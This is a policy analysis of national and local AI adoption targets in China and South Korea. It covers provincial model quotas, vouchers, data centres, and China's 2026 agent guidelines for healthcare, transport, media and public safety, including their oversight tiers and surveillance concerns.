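According to *Two departments* (2026), a translation of the notice edited by Chen Wenfang, each province picks at least three industries. In each industry, it compiles at least five shared datasets and builds at least one general model, with five cases of use. It also identifies at least 30 promising scenarios per industry, builds a specialized model or agent for each scenario, and uses each one in at least three cases. That makes at least 90 specialized models or agents and 285 cases of use per province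 (270 for the specialized ones and 15 for the industry models).

Provinces had to submit their plans by 30 May, a progress report by 30 August and a final report by 30 November. A province that began work when its plan was due had six months to build 90 models or agents, or one every two days. The two agencies promised that they would send experts to check progress and would favour regions with good results when handing out support and projects. An MIIT official quoted by Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, said the numerical requirements and staged assessments were meant to ensure the work got done.

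If each of the mainland's 31 provincial-level governments delivered the minimum of 90 scenarios, they would have 2,790 by the end of November 2026, more than five times the 500 that the manufacturing opinions call for by 2027. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 500 are "typical" scenarios for wide use, and the agencies may intend to choose the best from a longer list. But each province must first deliver its 90 scenarios, even if it has fewer good ideas.

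Some provinces have added their own numerical targets. Lu Yichen (2026), a reporter for an electronics industry newspaper, describes a Zhejiang plan to open 600 scenario opportunities and hold 200 matchmaking events by 2028. Lu reported in March that Jiangxi wants 100 typical AI scenarios by 2027, along with 10,000 firms making deep use of the industrial internet. Matchmaking events are easy to count, but holding one doesn't mean that a firm has started using AI.

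### Shanghai's three "ten millions"

Shanghai's plan for smart terminals shows how a target for using AI can become a target for producing AI devices. In *上海市智能终端产业高质量发展行动方案（2026-2027年）* (2025), the city's Commission of Economy and Informatization sets 2027 goals of ten million units each for AI computers, AI phones and other new AI devices. The commission also wants the city's device industry to exceed 300 billion yuan (about $42 billion) and to include at least three consumer brands with global influence.

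The details suggest that the commission is counting devices made by Shanghai's industry. It wants a production base that can make ten million computers a year, and it wants to add the capacity to make phones, which the city lacks. If so, AI glasses made in Shanghai and sold in Brazil would count, but an AI phone made in Shenzhen and used by a Shanghai resident would not. This choice is understandable because a city government can attract a factory more easily than it can persuade older residents to use AI phones.

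A National Bureau of Statistics survey of 4,065 residents of Pudong, the district that contains Shanghai's financial centre, gives a rough idea of AI use in the city. It found that 41.9% had used generative AI, according to the newspaper 中国信息报 (2026). That is close to the national rate at the end of 2025, though the two surveys used different methods. Making 30 million devices in Shanghai would not necessarily change the share of Pudong residents who have used generative AI.

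Other Shanghai programmes come closer to measuring adoption. In August 2025, the commission and two other city agencies issued a plan for 3,000 manufacturers to apply AI within three years. The plan came out ten days before the date on the State Council's Opinions, so the 70% target cannot have caused it. The commission responded to the Opinions on 1 September, six days after their release. In *关于贯彻落实国家“人工智能+”行动组织开展2025年度上海市“人工智能+”行动项目申报工作的通知* (2025), it invited firms to apply for AI Plus funding and aimed for at least 200 benchmark projects by the end of 2027.

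Some of those projects have to attract customers. A free-to-download game made with AI needs over a million users and annual revenue above 10 million yuan. An AI service that gives investment advice needs over 100,000 users and revenue above 1 million yuan. These thresholds would be harder for a firm to fake than a count of launches, because people have to use the product and somebody has to pay for it.

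### Pilot bases, scenarios and first users

One way local governments create early demand is through pilot bases (中试基地), where developers can test products between the laboratory and mass production. China has more than 30 national bases for AI applications, according to Xinhua, in fields such as manufacturing, energy, transport and health care. They give developers real settings to work in, check whether the products work, and turn the results into standards for other firms. In Jinan, for example, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building an industrial software base, which will set up 20 demonstration scenarios.

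Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong province, has a national pilot base for mobile devices. In April 2026 the city's project guide offered 26 tasks to any firm that could do them, each with requirements to meet by the end of the year. A team working on AI glasses has to provide at least four smart functions and 25 prototypes. AI door locks require 40 prototypes, and AI speakers require 46. The 11 device tasks together require about 350 prototypes, and a team could pass without selling anything. That is reasonable for a pilot base, whose work ends before mass production starts, but it would be misleading to report the prototypes as adoption.

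The guide sets pass marks based on results for its 15 factory tasks. A system that predicts machine failures must cut unplanned downtime by 30%, and one that analyses quality problems must cut the defect rate by at least 10%. With honest measurements before and after, a factory could meet either mark only if the AI did something useful.

"Opening" a scenario means the owner of a factory, port or public service lets AI suppliers try their products there. Shanghai's commission describes this as a new type of policy tool. It could help both suppliers, who need data and sites to improve their products, and buyers, who want to see a product work before they pay for it.

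State-owned firms are often the first to act. The manufacturing opinions encourage those under the central government to experiment with AI and provide large-scale scenarios for using it. The State Council or the Communist Party's Central Committee appoints the heads of these firms, according to CSET's translator, so the encouragement probably influences them more than it would a private company. In the resonance campaign, each participating central firm must cover at least one industry.

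The same approach extends to robots. Provincial industry departments and central state firms are to use a planning form on the Beijing government's website to enter the number of robots they will deploy by November 2026. The sample entry is for ten robots that plug high-voltage test connectors into battery packs, a job that exposes workers to electric arcs. In that entry, the robots must succeed at least 99% of the time and take no more than 15 seconds per operation.

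Shanghai wants to use public procurement to create a market for new devices. It also funds the first uses of new AI software, covering up to 30% of the contract value, to a maximum of 20 million yuan.

### Vouchers and rebates

The most direct tool is money. Compute vouchers repay part of what a firm spends on renting AI chips, model vouchers repay part of what it spends on using another company's model, and corpus vouchers help it buy training data. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of compute vouchers, 300 million yuan of model vouchers and 100 million yuan of corpus vouchers. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) puts the compute vouchers at about $84 million.

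The terms vary widely between cities. Zhuhai's government proposed a total of 500 million yuan for compute vouchers in a March 2025 draft. Wenzhou's scheme, set out in 温州市人民政府办公室's *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025), offers each firm much less. The table shows what a firm with a computing bill of 10 million yuan could get in a year.

| City | Share of the bill | Limit per firm per year | Subsidy on 10 million yuan |
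|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuhai (draft) | Up to 50%, or 60% for firms with registered AI services | 10 million yuan | Up to 5 or 6 million yuan |
| Shanghai | Up to 30% from the city | None stated | Up to 3 million yuan |
| Wenzhou | Up to 30% for Chinese computing technology, 10% for other | 500,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan |

Under Shanghai's rules, the city and its districts can together pay up to the full bill for up to a year, with priority for young and small firms. Wenzhou's higher rate is meant to favour Chinese technology, but this firm would receive the same amount at either rate because it would reach the limit.

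Compute vouchers mainly help firms that develop AI. Model vouchers are closer to an adoption subsidy, since they can pay up to half of a contract to use an existing model, but Shanghai gave them only half as much money. In July 2026 the commission introduced further support to carry out the manufacturing opinions. It offers up to 40 million yuan for renting computing power to build industrial models and agents, but at most 5 million for applying another company's model. It also offers up to 20 million for a manufacturer that becomes an exemplary user of AI, and up to another 20 million for AI devices such as phones, glasses and companion robots.

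China's trade-in scheme gives consumers rebates on new goods. The June consumer plan encourages local governments to use the scheme to subsidize new-generation smart terminals, according to China Services Information Platform's *China unveils measures to boost 'AI plus consumption'* (2026). Fujian province was planning rebates for smart home products that same month. Its draft rules, *福建省2026年智能家居产品购新补贴实施细则（征求意见稿）* (2026), would take 15% off smart toilets, exercise machines, massage chairs and cleaning robots, up to 1,500 yuan per item.

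Fujian's officials wrote that they had taken the province's industrial strengths into account, which may be why the rebates cover toilets. None of these products belongs to the seven types that the GB/Z 177 device standard covers. If the government uses that standard to measure adoption, the rebates could raise sales of "smart" goods in Fujian without increasing the number of devices counted.

### Data centres without demand

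Data centres are the clearest case of officials chasing numbers. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's collection that local governments raced to build them to meet regional digitalization targets and national performance indicators, often ignoring whether the local grid could cope, whether the area was ready for AI, or whether anyone wanted the computing power. Schaefer gives no figure for idle capacity and is describing earlier targets, not the 70% goal, but the same local governments now have to deliver AI Plus.

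Goals for computing capacity remain common. In December 2024 Shanghai's government set a goal of exceeding 100 exaflops of AI computing power by the end of 2025. (One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.) Jinhua, a smaller city in Zhejiang, aims for 4.5 exaflops and a centre with 10,000 AI chips by 2027. A city meets such a goal once it has installed the machines, even if no one uses them.

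Beijing's response in the Five-Year Plan is to take back some control over where data centres go. It is also building a national computing network that can send work to underused centres, and it wants more organizations to use public clouds, in which many customers share a large provider's machines. Jinhua has already promised to put its capacity under a provincial scheduling platform. But these measures address the supply of computing, and a scheduling platform can fill idle machines only if there is enough work elsewhere.

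The push for adoption may also work against the Five-Year Plan's goal of reducing scattered hardware. Schaefer cites a state-backed think tank's estimate that China's cloud utilization rate is about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, and blames state firms and agencies that prefer to run their own machines. Ministries want these same organizations to be the first users of AI. The manufacturing opinions promote "all-in-one machines", servers that come with an AI model already installed. A state firm that buys one can show that it has adopted AI, but it also adds to the scattered hardware.

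### Who pays, and for how many copies

Much of the cost falls on local governments. In the resonance notice, the two agencies tell local authorities to provide financial support but don't specify any funding of their own. The manufacturing opinions rely on existing funding channels and a national investment fund. In Wenzhou, the city government sets the voucher rates and the districts pay. The rebates in Fujian's draft would end on 31 December 2026 or when the money runs out, whichever comes first.

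These terms suggest that local governments are trying to limit what they spend, though they don't show that AI Plus has put any of them in financial difficulty. They also mean that a rich city can buy more adoption than a poor one. Chongqing makes a small allowance for this by halving the minimum investment it requires for smart factories in some of its outlying counties.

Duplication is another possible source of waste. Under the manufacturing opinions, officials should guide firms towards complementary strengths and prevent "rat race" competition (内卷), in which too many firms crowd into the same business. The resonance campaign follows this advice by letting each province choose industries that suit it. But 31 provinces choosing three industries each from a list of 20 makes 93 choices, so each industry would have between four and five provincial models on average. Some competition between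 them may be useful, but an industry such as furniture probably doesn't need four or more provincial models.

### Adoption for show

There is little direct evidence that officials or firms fake AI adoption. The closest is Xinhua's report in December 2026 that many earlier applications never got beyond sample projects. A sample project isn't fake, but a local government can announce it as a success even if it is never used more widely.

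In *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), the commission limits Shanghai's vouchers to services from suppliers that have no ties to the buyer. Otherwise two branches of the same group could bill each other for computing and keep the subsidy. Applicants for compute vouchers must supply usage logs with start and end times to the second, which reviewers can spot-check. Auditors examine contracts, accounts and bank records, and a firm that breaks the rules must repay the subsidy.

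The application form also compares the chip time a firm rented with the chip time it used. In the sample entry, a firm rents 128 chips for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days, and uses 10,190 of them (88%). This usage rate is a better measure than the size of a data centre because it would reveal whether a firm left rented chips idle. It can't show whether the work was worth doing, and the form's column for results is filled in by the applicant.

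Chongqing's software policy gives 500,000 yuan to a firm that registers a generative AI model with the national internet regulator for the first time. Registration allows the firm to offer the product to the public, but the firm receives the award even if few people use it.

The city is stricter with factories. Under *2026年重庆市基础级智能工厂（数字化车间）和先进级智能工厂条件*, a plant must cut operating costs by at least 15% and raise production efficiency by at least 10% to be recognized as a basic smart factory. Unlike most of the national counts, these conditions reward results. But in most of the city the project must also cost at least 5 million yuan, so a factory there that made the same gains with 2 million yuan of software would not qualify.

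## Agents in Chinese healthcare, transport, media and public safety

China's 70% target covers AI agents as well as devices. On 8 May 2026 the internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China, or CAC), the planning agency (NDRC) and the industry ministry (MIIT) issued guidelines on what agents should do and how officials should supervise them. The guidelines set no adoption quota for healthcare, transport, media, public safety or any other sector.

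The agencies support mandatory technical standards "in sectors such as healthcare, transportation, media, and public security", according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. A mandatory standard sets requirements that a product has to meet, such as passing a security test. It doesn't oblige a hospital to buy the product, and it may slow adoption at first because developers need time to comply.

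### Nineteen scenarios and no percentages

Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the agencies also describe 19 "typical application scenarios". Two are in scientific research, five in industry, three in consumption, four in public welfare and five in governance. Healthcare, transport and public safety have one scenario each, and a fourth, "information services", covers most of the media work. The other 15 include farming, finance, courts and public tenders.

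For most scenarios, the agencies ask firms and officials to "explore" or "develop" agents, without setting a number or deadline. According to Sinocism's translation, they want the work to start with easy uses and proceed step by step. This is more gradual than one would expect from a government with a 70% target for 2027.

In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official nevertheless cited the 70% goal and called the guidelines a concrete measure for carrying out AI Plus. The official did not divide the 70% among sectors. The guidelines could help meet the goal by making agents easier to build, connect and trust. *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (Tang, 2026) reports that the agencies also plan indicators for evaluating the development of agents. These might eventually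 provide a way to count agent use, which the target lacks.

### Who makes the decision

The agencies want developers to distinguish between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that an agent may make with the user's authorization, and decisions that an agent may make by itself. Users keep the right to know what an agent has decided and to make the final decision, and the agent must not exceed the authority they gave it.

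The guidelines don't assign particular actions to these classes. An agent arranging a patient's operation could reasonably compare appointment times by itself and pay the deposit once the patient has authorized it, while only the patient could consent to the surgery. But a developer might instead let the agent pay any bill below 200 yuan without asking. Geopolitechs raises the same problem with deleting files, emailing customers, submitting government forms and approving loans, and expects regulators to take an interest in what used to be ordinary product features.

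The user's final say is also more useful for decisions that can be reversed. A patient can cancel an appointment that an agent booked by mistake, but can't undo the disclosure if an agent sends their medical records to the wrong person. For irreversible actions, the final say is only useful if the user can exercise it beforehand, which in practice means requiring authorization.

### Two tiers of oversight

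Officials are to supervise agents more or less strictly depending on where people use them and how much harm they could do. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC's network of regulators and the sector's own authority are to decide which uses to permit. They can require developers to file details of a product with the regulator, submit it for testing, and recall it if it proves unsafe. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the agencies rely on companies to assess their own compliance and report information, and on platforms and industry bodies to set rules.

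The agencies do not list the sensitive sectors. Geopolitechs expects stricter treatment for agents in medical diagnosis, public security, finance, courts and government approvals. That seems likely, but regulators need not put a whole sector in one tier. They could reasonably treat an agent that schedules staff meetings at a hospital as doing office work.

The mandatory standards are at an early stage. On 27 June 2026 the Standardization Administration of China commissioned one on basic security requirements for agents, to be completed within 18 months (*国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知*, 2026). The drafters are the telecoms company China Mobile, a state standards institute and the national centre for responding to cyberattacks. If they finish on time, the standard will be ready around the end of December 2027, which is the latest reading of the deadline for the 70% target.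 It covers agents in general rather than any of the four sectors in particular.

Softer rules for agents have come sooner. On 1 July a national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released a practice guide for individuals and organizations that use agents. It covers agents from initial assessment to retirement, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. A national standard from June gives agents digital identities so that they can connect with one another. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* that the standard is meant to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents.

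In July, Baidu and other internet firms signed a pact on protecting personal information, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November, 20 organizations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and a research academy under MIIT, launched a broader "self-discipline convention". ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight commitments, including stronger security, user protection and faster deployment of agents in industry. The companies have therefore promised to restrain agents while also promoting their deployment, from which they profit.

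### The 15 July date

Some commentators report that the guidelines became enforceable on 15 July 2026. Nair, in *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework*, describes them as one of two binding regulations China activated that day. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, reports that China now requires filing, testing and recall for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public safety.

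Both are mistaken. The guidelines have no effective date, and the *China* entry on Digital Policy Alert, a site that tracks technology regulation, gives only their adoption date, 8 May. AlgeriaTech also merges two passages. The agencies name the four sectors in a passage on future mandatory standards. They mention filing, testing and recall in another, about sensitive sectors they don't name.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services are binding rules on AI that behaves like a person. The CAC and four other departments released them in April. They took effect on 15 July (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*) and apply to services that offer the public sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). According to the law firm Latham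 & Watkins, a provider must assess the safety of such a service and report to the provincial regulator before launching it, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

The confusion may have come from the word "agent". ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would shut down the personalized "AI agents" in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, on 15 July (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*). Some users objected because they had relied on these agents for long-term companionship. New rules took effect the same day, so a reader could easily have concluded that they covered every kind of agent.

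The two documents overlap somewhat. The May guidelines warn against emotional dependence on agents among children and older people, and the July rules can apply to an agent that keeps an older person company, though not to one that schedules trains.

| Document | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on AI agents | Issued 8 May 2026 | Policy guidance, no effective date |
| TC260 guide to using agents securely | Issued 1 July 2026 | Practice guide |
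| Rules on human-like AI services | In force 15 July 2026 | Binding on providers |
| Basic security requirements for agents | Due around December 2027 | Mandatory once in force |

Agent developers have to obey existing laws whether or not the guidelines apply. These include China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, which the TC260 guide draws on.

### Healthcare

The three agencies want medical agents to analyse scans, reason about diagnoses and draft treatment plans for individual patients. Other agents would manage medicines, operating schedules and records. The agencies are more cautious about agents that deal directly with patients, such as those that question people before an appointment or explain test results. They want hospitals to introduce these gradually.

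The dates come from an earlier plan, which the National Health Commission and four other authorities published in November 2025. By 2027 they want reliable health datasets, AI models for particular diseases, and widespread use of AI in primary care, clinical decisions and patient services (Wang, 2025, *Nation aims for AI-fueled healthcare*). By 2030 AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment should be basically universal in primary care, including village clinics. Hospitals in the top two of China's three grades should widely use AI to read scans and support clinical decisions (Xinhua, 2025, *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector*).

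These goals have no percentages, but "basically universal" is still an adoption target. It could be more demanding than the national goal of 90% for the same year, since a country where one clinic in ten had no AI would hardly have reached full coverage. However, the Chinese phrase, 基本实现全覆盖, refers only to coverage, so a village clinic could count even if its doctor rarely used the software. The plan also concerns medical AI in general, and much of that, such as software that marks suspicious spots on scans, isn't an agent.

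*促进规范人工智能深度融入健康服务*, an article on the health plan carried by the news site Huanqiu, describes a "digital doctor" already in use on a screen in the lobby of a community health centre in Beijing's Haidian district. When a visitor complains of a headache, it asks about stress and sleep and demonstrates relaxation exercises. It only gives advice, so it seems closer to a chatbot than to an agent. The article also mentions software that helps primary care doctors with diagnosis and checks prescriptions, and a device that assesses patients from photographs of their tongues. It doesn't report how often any of these tools is wrong.

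MERICS's *Fusion of AI and healthcare shows China is bullish* emphasizes an industrial motive for medical AI. The think tank expects large-scale use of AI in drug discovery, diagnosis and medical services to help Chinese firms become global leaders in biopharmaceuticals. If so, the government could have reasons to spread medical AI even where it benefits patients little.

The most detailed safeguards are in a draft guide that TC260 published for comment in June 2026. Doctors would remain the decision-makers and would have to review and confirm every diagnosis or treatment plan that AI suggests. Patients would have the right to know how far AI was involved and to refuse it, according to LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). The doctor's role would put diagnosis in the May guidelines' class of decisions that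 only the user can make, with the doctor as the user. The patient's right to refuse goes further than the May guidelines, which give rights only to users.

It is unclear how much a doctor's review would help. AI assistance is most valuable in a village clinic, where the doctor has no specialist to consult, but that doctor may also be the least able to notice a mistake. Suppose a clinic sees 50 patients a day and the AI makes a wrong suggestion for 4% of them, or two a day. A doctor who catches three-quarters of the errors will miss one every two days. If the doctor comes to trust the tool and catches only half, they will miss one every day. The guide would apply equally in both cases, and in both the doctor could show that they had confirmed every result.

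Industry standards fill some of the remaining gaps. The China Internet Association published one for agents that give health advice, *医疗健康行业智能体 健康咨询技术要求* (2025), and another for agents that check the quality of electronic medical records, *医疗健康行业智能体 电子病历质量管理智能体技术要求* (2025). Both took effect in January 2026. Associations rather than the state issue standards of this type, and companies choose whether to follow them.

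A patient harmed by such an error may struggle to get compensation. The Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so harm alone does not make the provider liable, according to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. But the official commentary puts a greater duty of care on developers and providers as their AI becomes more autonomous, which should make agents riskier for them than chatbots. The standard is stricter for AI in physical machines such as robots.

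### Transport

Transport has the best-documented agents of the four sectors. The May guidelines call for agents that detect traffic violations, warn of damaged infrastructure, direct the response to accidents, and manage the flow of vehicles, ships and aircraft.

The Ministry of Transport and six other departments had already issued a plan in September 2025. By 2027 they want AI widely used in typical transport settings, a system of large transport models in operation, and "a batch of agents" (一批智能体) in general use, according to CCTV News' *七部门:到2027年建成一批"人工智能+交通运输"标志性创新工程* (2025). By 2030 they want AI deeply integrated into the industry and China among the world leaders. These goals are even looser than those for health, because "a batch" can be any number.

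Three months later, the ministry published *综合交通运输大模型智能体创新应用典型案例（第一批）* (2025), a casebook of 102 agents. If that number counts as a "batch", the ministry has met that part of its 2027 goal. The table gives five examples.

| Agent's task | Where | Result reported by its operator |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling ships through canal locks | 28 locks in northern Jiangsu | Over 99% of scheduling automatic, waiting time down by at least 20% |
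| Forecasting crowds on the metro | 517 stations in Shanghai | Over 95% of crowd warnings accurate |
| Managing traffic and toll problems | Over 5,000 km of motorway in Jiangsu | Toll problems that need staff down by 30% |
| Finding damage in tunnels | 50 tunnels in Fujian | Over 90% of cracks found, and over 70% of other defects on average |
| Inspecting ships' engine rooms | Laboratory tests | Main functions verified, not yet in service |

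The canal system comes closest to an agent that makes its own decisions. It schedules more than 2,600 ships a day, so if the 99% figure applies to ships, human dispatchers handle at most about 26 a day. They could still overrule the system when something looks wrong, but reviewing every decision would use up most of the time saved.

According to a note in the casebook, the organizations supplied the material themselves, and the ministry was choosing examples for others to copy, so the results probably look better than those of a typical agent. Most entries also lack a comparison group. For instance, Jiangsu's motorway company reports that 198 fewer kilometres of road were congested during the 2025 National Day holiday than a year before, but the weather or how people planned their trips could explain some of that change.

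The tunnel inspection system has the most useful figures for judging errors. It works at least 20 times as fast as human inspectors but may miss up to 30% of defects other than cracks, such as leaks. It could still be an improvement if its speed allows more frequent inspections or if people also check the same tunnels, but that speed would be a poor reason to stop sending inspectors.

In June 2026 the ministry set out 41 scenarios for AI in transport in *"人工智能+交通运输"典型应用场景建设指引（第一批）* (2026). They include convoys of self-driving trucks, river boats that sail in formation, and airports where facial recognition replaces boarding passes. The ministry mostly "encourages" or "supports" these projects and sets no adoption rate for any of them.

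The ministry's safeguards are more concrete for vehicles and vessels than for software. It wants developers to test self-driving systems in simulations, then on closed tracks and on real roads. For river convoys, the AI would normally steer, and people on shore could take over in extreme conditions. The 2025 plan also promises ethics reviews and better data protection, but passengers could not rely on these commitments without detailed rules.

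### Media

In media, the agencies encourage publishers and online platforms to develop agents that analyse users, plan topics, edit articles, recommend content, moderate posts and translate in real time. The list also includes "emotional counseling" and "public opinion guidance", an established Chinese political term for steering public discussion in the direction the authorities want. The agencies set no numerical target or deadline for any of this work.

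The transport casebook describes such an agent at a government body, the Fujian Maritime Safety Administration, which oversees shipping off the province's coast. The agency built the publicity assistant for staff who were not used to online media. It collects trending topics, helps write and proofread posts, tracks how well they do, and monitors public opinion. Seven branch offices have tried it. The agency reports that producing an item now takes minutes instead of hours, and that some of its short videos have reached over 40 million views or viewers (触达量) across the internet.

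A maritime agency can legitimately use AI to publicize its work, but the assistant both writes for the public and monitors the public's reaction, and the same design would suit a propaganda office. Agents like this could extend censorship and propaganda because if an official can produce and track in minutes what used to take hours, a department with the same staff can respond to far more online discussions.

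The safeguards do little to address this concern, because some of them are controls on content. Under the May guidelines, agents must comply with "mainstream societal values" as well as the law, and developers should draw on the review systems of established professional institutions. A safety test for a news agent could therefore check whether it avoids subjects that the authorities consider harmful. Officials could set a numerical target for this, much as Chongqing's AI plan makes it binding that most of what models generate pass content checks. Stricter testing might then make medical advice more accurate while also reducing the amount of political news that readers receive.

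The three agencies say they want to protect users from false information, fraud, addiction and manipulation. AI can make each of these worse. None of the five questions in the CAC's published Q&A was about censorship. Geopolitechs describes the combination of opinion guidance, emotional intervention and risk warnings as a distinctly Chinese approach to digital governance, with avoiding social disorder as one of its practical priorities.

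A research institute under the national broadcasting regulator helped draft TC260's general guide to the safe use of AI, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则*, which the committee published for comment in January 2026. Transport, health, education and emergency-management bodies also took part. TC260 published drafts for health and education in June, so a more specific guide for media could follow.

### Public safety

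The public safety scenario combines two kinds of work that raise very different concerns. Some agents would help with accidents and disasters by watching for hazards, sending out rescue teams and supervising workplace safety. Others would recognize "abnormal behavior", warn of threats and help the authorities respond. The agencies also want robots for disaster rescue, security checks and handling dangerous materials. As with media, they give no number or date.

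Disaster work is the easier of the two to defend. The transport ministry's 2026 scenarios include systems that detect landslides, fog and ice on roads and estimate the damage within minutes. At sea, drones and unmanned boats would search together for survivors. One system in the casebook uses drones and roadside sensors to monitor more than 2,500 kilometres of motorway in several provinces. Its operator reports that the average time to detect an incident fell from 30 minutes to three, and that the system warned of slope collapses. It makes sense to accept many false alarms in this work, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary trip while a missed landslide can kill people.

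The balance changes when the alarm concerns a person. The transport ministry wants railways to recognize abnormal passenger behaviour, and mentions this in the same sentence as personalized service recommendations. Neither the ministry nor the three agencies define "abnormal". The term could cover climbing onto the tracks, but also pacing, sleeping on a bench or holding up a sign.

Even a system with a low error rate would mostly flag the wrong people if real threats were rare. Suppose 200,000 passengers pass through a station in a day and 20 of them pose a danger. A system that catches 95% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 19 correct alerts and about 2,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct. Police could still find the system useful if checking an alert took a few seconds, but they would be checking about 2,000 innocent people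 a day.

Hangzhou's metro company uses AI to watch for construction work that could damage its tunnels, drawing on 1,100 public cameras and 594 of its own. According to the company's figures, the system has raised more than 18,000 alarms, and the company has dealt with 739 hazards, or about one for every 24 alarms. Many of the alarms may have been repeat sightings of the same digger, so this isn't a false-alarm rate, but it does show how much sorting someone still has to do.

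Suzhou's transport authority has gone further towards monitoring people and businesses. Its enforcement agent combines more than 100 types of data with 72 algorithms to build digital profiles, predict violations and carry out 动态布控, roughly "dynamic surveillance and control". In about 32,500 automated patrols it produced over 1,000 leads, and the authority turned more than 700 into work orders for enforcement staff. Complaints about taxi drivers overcharging fell by 19% in the first half of 2025, a plausible benefit for passengers. The authority doesn't report how many of the 700 cases involved a real violation, or what happened to drivers the system wrongly flagged.

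The three classes of decision offer those drivers little protection. The right to know and the final say belong to the agent's user, who in enforcement is the official. The draft health guide would let patients refuse AI, but the May guidelines give no such right to drivers the system profiles or passengers it films. An official who reviews each alert may well prevent some mistakes, but the person under suspicion has to rely on that official's judgement.

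In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission issued *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which cover large models in government. The guidelines caution agencies against indiscriminate adoption and urge lower-level governments to use the same systems as their superiors. Sharing systems could reduce the number of badly tested ones in small towns, but it could also spread a faulty or very intrusive system to every town in a province.

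The CAC says that development and security can support each other. Its official acknowledged that agents could leak private information, act without permission or get out of control. The CAC's response to these general risks is to manage agents' permissions, trace what they do, and build in security at every stage from research to deployment. These measures could stop a police agent from leaking files or searching a database without permission, but they would not limit what the police may authorize it to do.

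## South Korea's changing targets for firms and factories

South Korea's adoption targets are clearer than China's about what they count, usually companies or manufacturers. But its ministries have kept changing the unit, the level and the starting point. Most of the targets are for 2030, so they can look like revisions of a single goal even though they measure different things.

### From 30% of firms to 40% of manufacturers

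In January 2023, the industry ministry wanted 30% of companies to use AI by 2030, up from an estimated 1%, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to have 30% of businesses utilize AI technologies by 2030*. The ministry set aside only 1 billion won (about $800,000) for five projects that year but planned to expand the programme.

An article on Korean manufacturing in China's People's Daily, *半导体产业快速增长 AI技术应用仍显不足 韩国谋求制造业结构创新* (2026), dates a much higher target of 70% for industry to an industrial plan from September 2025, after Lee Jae-myung had become president. The target is sometimes attributed instead to the national AI strategy of September 2024, along with a target of 95% for the public sector. Neither number appears in the official account of the meeting where President Yoon Suk Yeol's government presented that strategy, the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration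 of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024), or in Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Administration "Securing 10 AI Unicorns and 200,000 Talents by 2030"*, which reports plans for eight industries and 18 public services. The People's Daily article gives no rate for the public sector, so the 95% figure remains unconfirmed.

In February 2025 the Ministry of SMEs and Startups set goals for small firms. One is to raise their use of AI, presumably to 50% by 2027, though a machine-translated notice, Smart City Korea's *Announcement of 'AI Utilization and Expansion Plan through Fostering AI Startups'* (2025), has "to 2027% by 50". Another, in the ministry's own text, 중소벤처기업부's *AI 스타트업 육성을 통한 AI 활용 확산방안* (2025), is for South Korea to rise from 12th to 5th in the world for small firms' use of AI by 2027.

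Finance minister Koo Yoonchul announced the manufacturing target on 19 September 2025. The government aims to raise the share of manufacturers using AI from under 5% to 40% by 2030, and the number of pilot "AI factories" from 26 in 2024 to 500, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Adoption Rate in Manufacturing to Reach 40% by 2030*. Participating firms can together get 200 billion won in loans and up to 10 trillion won in insurance. South Korea has about 60,000 small manufacturers, so the pilots, like China's benchmark enterprises, matter mainly as models for other firms.

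The 40% and 70% goals therefore seem to date from the same month. They are compatible if "industry" includes services and service firms adopt AI at a much higher rate than manufacturers. If manufacturers made up a quarter of all firms and 40% of them used AI, 80% of the other firms would have to use it for the total to reach 70%.

### What changed after the 40% target

The government's next major plan put more weight on world rankings and deadlines for ministries. The December 2025 draft contained 98 tasks and aimed for first place in "physical AI" (AI that senses its surroundings and acts through machines such as robots) by 2030, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Leap Action Plan Announced*. The final version, the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (February 2026), has 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, about four-fifths of them due by the end of 2026.

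The plan's summary also calls for South Korea to become the world's top manufacturing country by 2030, but it sets no target rate of AI adoption for firms. The committee did set numerical targets for chips. It wants the government to acquire at least 50,000 advanced AI chips by the end of 2028, and Korean firms to raise their share of the world market for system semiconductors from about 3% to at least 10% by 2030.

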